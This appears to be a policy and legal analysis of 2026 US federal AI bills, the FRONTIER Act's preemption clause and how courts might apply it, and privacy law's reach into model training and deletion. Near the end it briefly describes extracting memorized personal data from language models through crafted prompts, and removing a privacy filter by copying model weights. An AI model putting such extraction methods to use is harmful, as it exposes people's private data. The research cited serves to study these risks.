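In March Blackburn released a full draft called the Trump America AI Act. It would limit state regulation of AI development while keeping some of the states' consumer-protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In the December summary, the section on frontier developers would have preempted state law on the same subject that the federal rules covered. Obernolte and Trahan took a broader approach in June, then settled in July on one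 similar to the summary's.

### The June draft

According to LawAI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws. Trahan wrote that one reason she joined him was the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them in releasing the draft on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

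Trahan told critics that the draft changed state power but did not remove it, because states would still handle discrimination, deception and harm to consumers. Trahan's office listed civil rights, workplace protection, copyright and consumer privacy among the generally applicable laws that would remain in force. People could also still bring product liability claims.

Accounts differed on whether the draft would override the state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner reported that it would not, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the state requirements, meaning that Congress would adopt national versions and state attorneys general could help enforce them. That makes DLA Piper's reading more likely. California officials could still have helped enforce a frontier safety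 law, but it would have been a federal law that California's legislature could not strengthen.

The draft would also have displaced some state laws without creating an equivalent federal duty. Developers below the frontier would no longer have had to publish the training-data summaries that AB 2013 requires. The draft would also have overridden part of California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. A federal standards agency would have developed voluntary standards instead.

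Trahan's office presented the three-year limit on preemption as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject, but the draft text gave the new auditing duties the same limit (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). If Congress did nothing, the states would recover their powers when the federal audits ended.

Much of the opposition was to preemption itself, and some of it began before the draft was public. On May 21, a coalition letter posted by the Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged Trahan to reject any deal preempting state AI laws. After the release, Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected that the draft left oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Massachusetts state senator Michael Moore joined legislators from other states in warning that a federal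 framework could severely weaken the state's consumer protections, including its data privacy laws.

The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu of California, also criticized the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue," according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Lieu had previously led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte, so this was not a refusal to work with Republicans on AI.

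### Why the July bill preempted less

Obernolte and Trahan collected comments for seven weeks and then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill covers much less than the June draft, and its preemption clause is narrower too. The draft would have displaced state laws on model development as a whole. Section 9 of the bill would displace state laws on only three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, how outsiders audit or verify them, and which incidents they report.

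AB 2013 would probably survive this version, because section 9 covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. SB 942's watermarking rule has even less to do with the three subjects. A state could also require developers to test their models for bias, as long as the rule was not about catastrophic risk.

The list of protected state laws became more specific at the same time. The sponsors' summary of the June draft had no separate exemption for minors. The July text has one, so a state law on children's use of chatbots can qualify even if it is not generally applicable. This removes the doubt that the March framework had created. The bill also lists privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws among those that states may use to regulate deployers and users.

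The July bill is harder on the states in one respect. The June draft's freeze would have expired after three years, but Section 9 of the July bill has no expiry date, so its narrower preemption would last until Congress repealed it.

The best evidence that criticism changed the bill comes from Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. It opposed the June draft because the preemption clause would have kept states from passing even light transparency and evaluation rules. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, the group endorsed the FRONTIER Act as "the best proposal (so far)." *ICYMI*, a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, gives this account and says the narrower clause answered the group's central concern. Trahan had an interest in presenting the bill as a response to good advice, but the text did change in the direction Public Knowledge wanted. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization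 that works on AI auditing, had also been concerned about the June draft and welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement but noted that it still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The draft had protected whistleblowers, but the bill dropped that protection along with most of the draft's other titles.

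The July bill also moved further from what the White House had asked for. It would leave in place state laws that burden the use of AI, state penalties on developers for other people's misuse, and most state rules on development. It would also impose binding federal duties, although Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. If the sponsors had mainly been trying to win over the administration, they would presumably have kept the broader clause.

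### How committees affect what is in a bill

House rules may explain some of the gaps in the July bill. The Speaker refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, and each committee can slow it down, so the sponsor of a bill that covers fewer subjects has fewer committee chairs to persuade.

The June draft covered matters that fall under many committees. It would have raised the fines in the federal fraud statutes and added penalties for using AI to impersonate government officials, both matters for the Judiciary Committee. It would also have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, a matter for the committee that handles labor law. The July bill, which Trahan's office described as an update of the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft, omits all of these provisions.

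The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It did not refer the bill to the Judiciary Committee, although the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to notify the Judiciary committees of any emergency order. House rules give Judiciary jurisdiction over copyright, so the House would almost certainly have referred the bill there too if it had included a section on training data and copyright.

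The sponsors have not given this as their reason for leaving copyright out, and it may not have been the main one. The White House had already asked Congress not to interfere with the courts on the central question. A dispute about authors' rights would also have been hard to fit into a bill on weapons and loss of control.

Committee jurisdiction is an even weaker explanation for leaving out privacy. Energy and Commerce has handled the major consumer privacy bills in recent years and handles much of the legislation on children's online safety, so the sponsors could have included either subject without adding a committee. But they would have had to write federal standards that both parties could accept, and Congress has failed for years to agree on a general privacy law.

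### The November revisions

Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, the party's own AI plan would probably replace the bipartisan deal, with fewer concessions on preemption. Democrats won both chambers on November 3. On November 19 Trahan published proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act, which would change the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum that states could exceed.

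The timing suggests the election mattered, since Trahan no longer needed to offer preemption to get a bill through a Republican House. But pressure for a floor had been building for months. Advocacy groups had asked Senate leaders for one in September, and the other two serious proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, also leave stronger state laws in place.

A federal minimum standard would fail to deliver most of what the argument against a patchwork of state laws was meant to achieve, because companies would still have to follow each state's stricter rules. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner to avoid that result.

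H.R. 9925 still contains the July preemption clause, because publishing revisions does not amend a bill. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A new version would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and the administration's published position is still that Congress should preempt burdensome state AI laws.

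## How would a court decide whether a state AI law is exempt from federal preemption?

Suppose Congress had enacted the FRONTIER Act as it stood in July, and California's attorney general then sued a developer for failing to publish a safety plan under SB 53. The developer could argue in its defense that federal law preempts that requirement. It could also sue first and ask a federal judge to block enforcement. The judge would first ask whether the preemption clause covers the state law. Only if it does would the judge need to decide whether an exemption protects it.

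Courts used to presume that Congress does not displace state law unless it clearly means to. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that this presumption no longer applies when a federal statute has a preemption clause. A state therefore can't count on winning close cases, so much depends on the clause's exact wording.

### From "relating to" to "specifically regulating"

The broadest wording common in preemption clauses displaces state laws "relating to" a subject. Congress used it in 1978 for airlines' rates, routes and services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court relied on those words to stop states from enforcing guidelines on airfare advertisements, even though the guidelines applied ordinary consumer protection law. If Congress displaced every state law "relating to" AI models, states might be unable to apply even a general rule on truthful advertising to a chatbot.

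The CAN-SPAM Act, a 2003 federal law on junk email, is much narrower and preempts a state law only if that law "expressly regulates" commercial email. Bullock calls this a facial test, in which the court checks whether the text of the state law names and regulates commercial email. An ordinary trespass law is not preempted, even if an internet provider uses it to sue a spammer.

Section 121 of the June draft circulated in the U.S. House of Representatives used a phrase somewhere between the two: "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase, according to Bullock, so no precedent settles what it means. A court could apply a facial test, or a functional one and ask whether the state law has the effect of regulating development.

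Suppose one state forbids companies to train a chatbot to declare its love for users, and another forbids them to offer a chatbot that does so. The training ban fails both the facial and the functional test. The ban on offering passes the facial test because it concerns a product on the market. It probably also passes the functional test if companies can comply by filtering the chatbot's replies, but it may not if they have to retrain the model.

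### What the Supreme Court decided about slaughterhouses

The leading example of a functional test is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had prohibited slaughterhouses from buying or butchering animals that could not walk, and from selling their meat. Federal rules let some pigs that could not walk go to slaughter after an inspection. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from imposing requirements on a slaughterhouse's operations that add to or differ from the federal ones.

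The Court unanimously held that federal law preempted California's sales ban, even though selling meat is not obviously part of operating a slaughterhouse. It reasoned that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses," because a slaughterhouse that may not sell the meat has to stop butchering the animal. If the ban had survived, any state could have regulated slaughterhouses by writing its rules as limits on sales.

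Bullock draws on this case and similar rulings under federal statutes on energy efficiency, air pollution and trucking to argue that courts would judge state laws under the June draft by their practical effect.

The comparison has limits, some of which Bullock acknowledges. The clauses in those older cases were broader and had no word like "specifically." The June draft's findings also describe its purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and a law can affect something without targeting it. Most importantly, the draft expressly protects state laws on the "distribution, offering, or use" of AI products, whereas California had no such exemption to rely on for meat sales. If a judge treated every rule on offering a chatbot as a disguised rule on training, that exemption would protect very little. A court might therefore accept that a law aimed mainly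 at development is preempted, but hesitate to strike down a product rule just because retraining is the easiest way to comply.

The Supreme Court also suggested that a state ban on slaughtering horses for food might be acceptable, because the horses would never reach a slaughterhouse. By analogy, a state that banned AI companions for children outright might be in a stronger position than one that allowed them only if companies trained them in a particular way.

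### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

Section 9 of the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would bar states from adopting or enforcing a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in a "Covered Subject Area." The three areas are disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing area also includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer obtain a certificate or other approval before releasing a model, or give an outside assessor access to model weights or training data.

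The functional test matters less here, because the clause lists particular kinds of duty. A ban on chatbots that declare their love would fall outside all three areas, whether a court saw it as a rule on sales or on training. But a court could still use the test against a state that tried to evade the clause. For example, a state might drop the duty to publish a safety plan and instead double a company's fines after any accident if it had not published one. A court following *National Meat* would probably treat those fines as a command to publish.

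Section 9 may also leave states free to ban dangerous models, which its sponsors probably did not intend. On this reading, a state could forbid the release of any model that gives substantial help with building a biological weapon, because that law would not require a disclosure, an audit or a report. The state could not make developers share their safety plans or submit to outside testing to prove that they had complied, but it could perhaps sue a developer that had plainly broken the rule.

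The developer would then argue implied preemption, claiming that Congress had chosen another standard, under which a model's benefits may outweigh its catastrophic risk, and that a flat ban conflicts with that standard. The exemptions in section 9 would not necessarily defeat this argument, because they limit only what "this section" displaces. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal car-safety law expressly preserved liability under state common law. The Supreme Court still blocked a lawsuit claiming that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints.

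### The four exemptions

Section 9(c) protects four kinds of state law, and each has its own limits.

**Generally applicable laws** are those that "do not target artificial intelligence developers." Unlike the June draft, the July bill does not mention common-law claims such as negligence, but it does protect generally applicable "requirements." In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this word normally includes common-law duties. The patient in *Riegel* therefore lost a lawsuit over a burst catheter, because the statute in that case displaced state requirements. Section 9(c) of the July bill preserves generally applicable ones, so the same reading would help an injured person.

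States may regulate how people and organizations deploy or use AI, including through privacy law, as long as they do not impose substantive obligations on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release. The exemption would cover a privacy law that told hospitals not to type patients' names into a chatbot, but not one that told the chatbot's developer to remove names from its training data.

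The developer would probably have to obey the training-data law anyway. That law requires removing names, not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report about catastrophic risk, so it never needed the exemption. The developer might argue that the condition shows Congress wanted to stop states from regulating training at all, but a limit on an exemption does not by itself prohibit anything.

The condition matters when a law on a protected subject also regulates one of the three covered areas. Suppose a privacy statute required developers to hire an outside auditor to check whether thieves could copy a model's weights, on the theory that the weights may contain memorized personal data. The developer would argue that this is an audit of its defenses against catastrophic misuse. If the court agreed, the privacy label would not exempt the statute from preemption, because the duty falls on a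 developer and concerns evaluation.

The exemption for protecting minors has no such condition. A state could require a developer to retrain a model, publish its test results or report incidents, as long as the law "specifically" relates to protecting minors from harm caused by the use of AI.

Under the exemption for state procurement and use, a state could refuse to buy a model that had not passed an outside audit, even though it could not require that audit by statute. The exemption refers to purchases and use by "State governments," while the preemption clause also binds cities and counties, so a city's purchasing rules would be less clearly exempt.

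Copyright is not on the list, although Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office named it when describing the June draft. The omission probably makes little difference, because copyright is mainly federal law and section 9 displaces only state and local law.

### Five state laws under both texts

The likely results below follow from the wording of the two texts, since no court has interpreted either one.

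| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 on frontier safety | Mostly falls | Publication and incident duties probably fall, at least where they exceed the federal ones; whistleblower protections probably survive |
| California's AB 2013 on training-data summaries | Very likely falls | Probably survives |
| Texas's TRAIGA bans on building certain AI systems | Almost certainly falls | Survives |
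| A duty to report on suicidal chatbot users | Probably survives | Probably survives, with more room for dispute |
| A duty to disclose safety plans for models below 10^26 operations | Probably falls | Appears to fall, but the state has a good counterargument |

**SB 53.** The June draft defined development to include evaluating a model before release and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. A safety plan under SB 53 describes those decisions. Trahan's office preferred to call this "federalizing" the California law, but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalization and preemption, so a judge would apply the same clause to SB 53 as to any other state law. California's best argument would have concerned incidents after a model's release, because the draft protected state laws on activities after deployment.

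That argument would not work in July, because section 9 lists incident reporting as a covered area. But SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because a ban on punishing employees who raise safety concerns is not a disclosure by the developer, an audit or a report to a government.

Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws the June draft would preempt, and Bullock considers preemption almost certain. The functional test alone doesn't quite settle the question, because a company can publish a summary of its training data without training any differently, and California could argue that the summary is part of offering the product. But the summary describes how the company built the model, and the sponsors' own list would make a judge reluctant to exempt the law.

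Under section 9, a developer would have to show that the disclosure "relates to" the assessment or mitigation of catastrophic risks. That is the same broad phrase as in the airline case, but here it is limited to catastrophic risks. A developer could argue that a training-data summary qualifies because it might reveal whether a model was trained on virology papers, which bears on biological weapons. A court would probably find that connection too remote, since the disclosure law applies equally to image generators.

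One provision of TRAIGA, the Texas AI law, forbids developing a system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. The law's bans would fail even a facial test under the June draft because the state wrote them as rules on development. Texas could still prosecute people under its ordinary criminal laws on child sexual abuse material, which do not single out AI.

Section 9 does not apply to these bans because they do not require anyone to disclose, audit or report anything. Texas would therefore not need an exemption, even for the provisions on deepfakes of adults.

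**Reports on suicidal users.** Suppose a state requires companies that run chatbots to tell its health department how many users expressed suicidal thoughts and how the chatbot responded. A company that built its own model would be both developer and deployer. The June draft would probably not preempt this law, because the conversations happen after release and the company can count them without retraining its model. DLA Piper expected laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to be unaffected. Bullock's doubts about chatbot laws apply less to this reporting rule than to a rule that chatbots must never encourage self-harm, which may require retraining.

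Under the July bill, the reporting rule is the more vulnerable of the two to preemption. Section 9 covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," and the company counts as a developer because it is not solely a deployer. The company would argue that a conversation with a suicidal user is a safety incident. The bill ties the disclosure and auditing areas to catastrophic risk, but the phrase about incidents omits the word "catastrophic." One of the bill's examples of an incident, the "material failure of a safety mitigation," could describe a chatbot that failed to show a crisis hotline number.

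The state would reply that the other examples are stolen weights, loss of control over a model and contributions to catastrophic harm. The next line of the bill covers "other events" that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm, which implies that the listed incidents do too. The sponsors' stated aims also help the state. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk." The state has the better argument, but the bill's wording gives a company grounds to sue.

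Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned of this kind of problem when the sponsors introduced the bill, saying that drafting issues might extend the preemption clause to laws on safety problems that AI creates for patients and consumers. ARI did not say which phrase it meant, but "safety or security incidents" is the most likely. A state that required AI vendors to report dangerous drug-dose recommendations would face the same dispute.

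Even if the state lost on that phrase, it could rely on the exemption for rules on deployers. It would argue that the company deploys the chatbot, and that a duty to count conversations does not regulate development, training, evaluation or release. The company would reply that the exemption cannot protect a reporting duty on a firm that the Act treats as a developer. A cautious legislature could put the rules for users under 18 in a separate statute, which would qualify under the exemption for minors, because a single law for all ages might not count as "specifically" protecting minors.

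Suppose a state requires safety plans for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a company has trained one with 6 × 10^25. The FRONTIER Act gives this company no duties, because its model falls below the federal threshold of 10^26. Yet section 9 appears to block the state's requirement too, because the three covered areas refer to "an AI model" instead of a frontier model, and the definition of an AI developer has no compute threshold. Neither law would then require the company to have a safety plan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued in a statement carried by Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." On this reading, section 9 would fail that test.

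The state would respond that the Act limits catastrophic risk to risks from a frontier developer's frontier model. If this company's model is not a frontier model, its developer has no catastrophic risks in the Act's sense, and a state law about its safety plan is outside the covered area. The headings of all three areas also support the state's reading because they begin with "Frontier AI." The company would reply that this reading makes the Act's choice of the words "an AI model" pointless. A court could go either way, though the definition is hard to avoid because it applies throughout the Act. The state would have a weaker case if it asked the company to report safety incidents, since that phrase does not use the defined term.

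The dispute would matter more if the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold. If the threshold rose to 10^27, the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer have federal duties. Under the company's interpretation, states still could not replace those duties with their own.

A state might also try to avoid preemption by choosing a lower threshold of harm. It could require plans for any accident that might kill more than ten people, and argue that this is not "catastrophic risk" because the Act's definition starts above 50. A court would probably block the requirement at least for the larger accidents, since the plans would also have to cover accidents that kill 500.

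### What counts as a "new" obligation

The bill does not define "new," and whether SB 53 survives could depend on what the word means. California would argue that an obligation is new only if a state creates it after the federal law takes effect. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so it would survive under that reading. The June draft barred states from letting a law "continue in effect," which plainly included existing laws. The July bill dropped those words and added "new," which gives California's argument some force.

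But states had already passed the three frontier AI laws that Rep. Lori Trahan's office named in its summary as the clause's targets, so the clause would miss all of them if "new" meant only later laws. Some judges would find that decisive. Others would give it little weight, because Congress votes on a bill's text, not a summary from one member's office.

A court might instead read "new" to mean additional to the federal duties. States could then enforce duties that match the federal ones but could not go further. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) is a loose precedent. Federal law displaced state requirements for medical devices that differed from or added to the federal ones, but the Supreme Court let patients sue under state duties that matched. SB 53 would do fairly well under this reading, since Bullock found that federal drafters had copied parts of it almost word for word into the June draft.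 California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would also add nothing to a 72-hour federal deadline.

This is probably the most sensible reading. It gives the word "new" a legal effect and still produces the single national standard the sponsors wanted. It would also let both California and the federal government sue companies over the same failures, which some of those companies presumably hoped to avoid.

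The word "substantive" is unclear too. A higher fine for breaking an existing federal duty might not be a substantive obligation, because the company would not have to do anything differently.

### Immediate effect and no end date

ARI objects that section 9 would displace state laws immediately, while the federal system of outside verification would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support part of this objection. If a reintroduced version of the July text became law on March 1, 2027, states would lose their powers that day. The Commerce Department would have until late August to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verification organizations. Large frontier developers would not have to publish a framework or hire a compliance auditor until March 1, 2028.

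During that first year, a developer could argue that federal law had displaced its California duty to publish a safety plan and that its federal duty had not yet started. California could avoid this gap if a court held that existing or matching state duties are not "new." The Commerce Secretary could still suspend a dangerous model during that year, but would have less information about which models were dangerous.

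The sponsors could have closed the gap by delaying section 9 until the federal duties began. In their published summary, they write that the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies," which is fair about the subjects it covers but not about when it takes effect.

ARI also objects that the preemption would never expire, "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws." Even with the June draft's three-year limit, Bullock had worried less about losing existing state laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models became more capable and their risks harder to deny. On the subjects that section 9 covers, that loss would continue indefinitely. Trahan argued that the bill would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on," and an expiry date would make that standard less dependable.

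### Which disputes a federal floor would end

Most of these arguments would no longer matter under the federal floor that Hashim and colleagues describe in Trahan's revised bill. California could keep and strengthen SB 53 regardless of what "new" meant. A state could require reports on suicidal users whether or not their conversations counted as safety incidents. State duties would continue while federal regulators wrote their rules, so there would be no first-year gap. Stronger state laws would also stay in force, so the bill would not need an end date for displacing them.

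Courts might still have to decide what "stronger" means. A 24-hour deadline for incident reports is stronger than a 72-hour one. It is harder to classify a state law that allows 96 hours but also covers near misses, or one that applies to developers below the federal threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the September coalition letter, which asked Congress to let states set "additional regulations beyond those set by Congress." That wording would more clearly protect state duties that the federal law lacks.

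A federal floor would not end implied preemption either. Suppose a state required AI companies to give hospitals 30 days' notice before shutting off a model, and the Commerce Secretary ordered an immediate suspension because the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could not obey both, so the federal order would prevail, even if the state's rule protected patients better.

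## Why is privacy handled outside frontier-model safety law?

Privacy law governs how companies collect, use and share personal data and when they must delete it. The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor indicator of how a company handles such data. A hospital could train a small model on 200,000 patient records with a few servers, and that model might reveal which patients have HIV. A frontier model trained only on computer code and physics papers would have far less personal data to reveal.

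Specialized medical models can leak information about patients. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) examined five models that turn brain scans into lists of numbers for other software to analyze. A simple classifier predicted patients' sex from one model's numbers alone, with about 91% accuracy on one dataset and 95% on another, although nobody had trained the model for that. Most medical files already record sex, but the study also tested whether the numbers could link two scans to the same patient. The models ranked differently on the two tests, so a developer that fixes one leak may still have the other.

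The danger also depends on what an outsider already knows. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) gives the example of an outsider with a partial list of someone's medications, which a model might use to suggest other illnesses or a rare diagnosis. A compute threshold doesn't measure how sensitive the records are or how much the person asking already knows.

The FRONTIER Act imposes no privacy duties. Its definition of catastrophic risk would not cover even a leak of 40 million customers' conversations, and section 9 leaves states free to apply privacy laws to companies that deploy or use AI.

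### The laws that already apply

Most of the general privacy law comes from the states. LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators* cites a count by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, of 23 states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws as of June 29, 2026. These laws typically let people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them, and refuse its sale. Some are not yet in force. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) lists four passed in 2026, with Oklahoma's and Louisiana's taking effect in January 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028.

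Most of these states leave enforcement to the attorney general. Vermont's governor vetoed a 2024 bill partly because it let some consumers sue, then in June signed a version without that right. Suresh (2026), in *To maximize consumer protection*, wants Massachusetts to let consumers sue under the privacy law it has yet to pass.

Newer state privacy rules mention AI directly. Paul Hastings' *New state privacy rules require businesses to assess high risk activities* notes that these rules increasingly emphasize disclosures about automated decisions and large language models. Connecticut, for example, requires companies to say in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train such models.

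Three federal laws matter most for AI.

**COPPA**, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. Since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule in 2025, services have also needed separate parental consent to give a child's data to another company for AI training. COPPA regulates children's data but has few rules on how a chatbot should talk to a child.

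The FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A company deceives its customers if it promises not to train on their files and then does. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, people can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, so it relies heavily on settlements that restrict what the company does next.

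HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, applies to health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle patient data for them, so its protection depends on who holds the data. If a patient types the same symptoms into a hospital's chatbot and a consumer chatbot, HIPAA normally protects only the first conversation. Privacy in the second depends on state law, the FTC and the company's own promises.

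HIPAA also lets a hospital share records for AI training without asking patients, provided it first removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, or an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. The rule is based on the assumption that these records are reasonably safe. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* warns that carefully written prompts can sometimes extract real data even from models trained on records described as anonymized.

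### Would a federal privacy law replace the state ones?

The leading federal privacy bill is the SECURE Data Act. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) shows that it was introduced on April 21 with 11 sponsors, all Republicans. One of them, Obernolte, was backing it when he introduced a separate frontier-model bill without privacy duties.

The bill would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions, the same broad phrase Congress used to preempt state airline laws. In *SECURE Data Act*, Zweifel-Keegan and Botero expect it to displace state consumer privacy laws, registries of data brokers (companies that trade in personal data) and possibly some industry-specific state laws. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and individuals could not sue. Existing federal privacy law would mostly stay as it is. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* lists exemptions for data already covered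 by federal laws on health, credit, education and finance, and the National Law Review adds that duties under COPPA would not change.

Supporters say the bill reflects what most states have already chosen. *Comparing recent federal data privacy bills* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, finds that it follows the consensus of state laws more closely than the failed federal bills of 2022 and 2024 did, and drops costly provisions from those bills. That is a fair argument in states with ordinary privacy statutes, but it does not work well for California. The state's privacy agency wrote to Congress in April that the bill would weaken opt-out rights, undermine California's deletion system for data brokers and omit risk assessments, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, watch me pull a rabbit out of my hat* (2026). *America needs a strong privacy law*, from the privacy advocacy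 group EPIC, objects that companies could keep collecting data for any purpose they disclosed in policies that few people read.

A software trade group, the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, EPIC and a former Texas privacy enforcer testified before a House subcommittee on June 3, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Members divided by party over preemption, according to Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan in September that the chance of a comprehensive law passing this year was "vanishingly small."

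Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January. Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* lists federal privacy legislation among the likely priorities of the new Democratic committee leaders. They may not insist on a law that only sets a national minimum and lets states go further. Frank Pallone, who is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, sponsored the 2022 bill, which would have preempted many state laws. According to Maynard Nexsen's *The SECURE Data Act*, that bill won committee approval but never reached a floor vote.

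### Where privacy law reaches into model development

California's rules on automated decision-making technology mainly govern how businesses use it. They cover software that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. From January 1, 2027, a business that uses such software must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the software reached a result, and in many cases let them opt out.

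Two duties in the same package of regulations apply earlier. A business must assess the privacy risks before it uses personal information to train software for significant decisions, or to train a system that recognizes faces or emotions. If it then sells decision-making software trained on personal information, it must give the buyer the facts it needs for its own risk assessment. A résumé-ranking program built on a single computer can trigger both duties. The SECURE Data Act would probably displace both.

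AB 1008, a California law enacted in September 2024, covers personal information held in the model itself. It amended the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) to include information in "abstract digital formats." The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) lists compressed files, encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" as examples. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared language models to data compression. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislature clarifies privacy obligations for AI models* reports her concern that a business might otherwise use a language model to compress personal information, presumably to claim that the law no longer applied.

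A language model is only partly like a compressed file. The file returns every word of the original, while the model reproduces some passages exactly, garbles others and loses most. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and other groups asked for a veto because they considered it "inaccurate and misleading" to call an AI system a format for personal data.

The word "systems" creates another problem. A version of the bill analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee had referred instead to "the model weights of artificial neural networks." Weights are one part of a system, which may also include a filter that blocks private information. If the weights contain a customer's address but the filter reliably stops the chatbot from revealing it, the company can argue that its system is not capable of outputting the address. The customer can answer that anyone who copied the weights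 could run them without the filter. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Letter on AB 1008* (2024) warned that the law's effects would depend on this distinction, and that neither the bill nor the CCPA defined an AI system.

The FTC can impose a blunter remedy by making a company destroy its model. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about facial recognition and had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, the FTC required the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to destroy algorithms built on data it had allegedly collected in violation of COPPA.

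These orders were meant to stop a company from keeping a product built with data it shouldn't have had, whether or not the model could reproduce anyone's data. Deleting a model is technically easy once the company knows which ones to delete. But Everalbum and Kurbo were small operations. For a developer that had spent $1 billion training a model, the same order would cost far more than most fines.

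### What a deletion request requires

A deletion request is technically much harder, because the company wants to keep the model and lose one person. Suppose a Californian who has used a chatbot for two years asks the company to delete everything it has collected from them. The CCPA allows 45 days to respond, and the company can extend that once by another 45. A thorough response would go roughly as follows:

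1. Delete the stored conversations, including any copies in datasets waiting for the next training run.
2. Find out which existing models trained on the conversations. This is possible only if the company kept records of what went into each training run.
3. Test whether those models memorized anything. An engineer can enter the first half of a message and see whether the model completes it word for word, then repeat the test with other prompts.
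4. If it does, retrain the model, alter its weights or block the output.
5. Test again, including on any compressed copies of the model that the company runs to save money.

The first step is plainly a legal duty. Whether AB 1008 requires the rest is unsettled, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* describes continuing disagreement among regulators and experts about whether models contain personal data. The CCPA's deletion right covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the act excludes much publicly available information. Someone whose old forum posts were scraped into a training set may therefore have no right to have them removed.

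Memorization is well documented. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) reports recovering more than 10,000 passages of ChatGPT's training data, some with real people's contact details, for about $200 in queries. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito et al., 2023) found that models reproduce more of their training data when the model is larger, when a passage appears many times in the data, and when the prompt supplies more of the original text. An address copied across 100 websites is therefore more likely to be reproduced than one typed once into a chat. The third step can also miss a memorized message, because a model that fails to complete it after 50 prompts may do so after the 51st.

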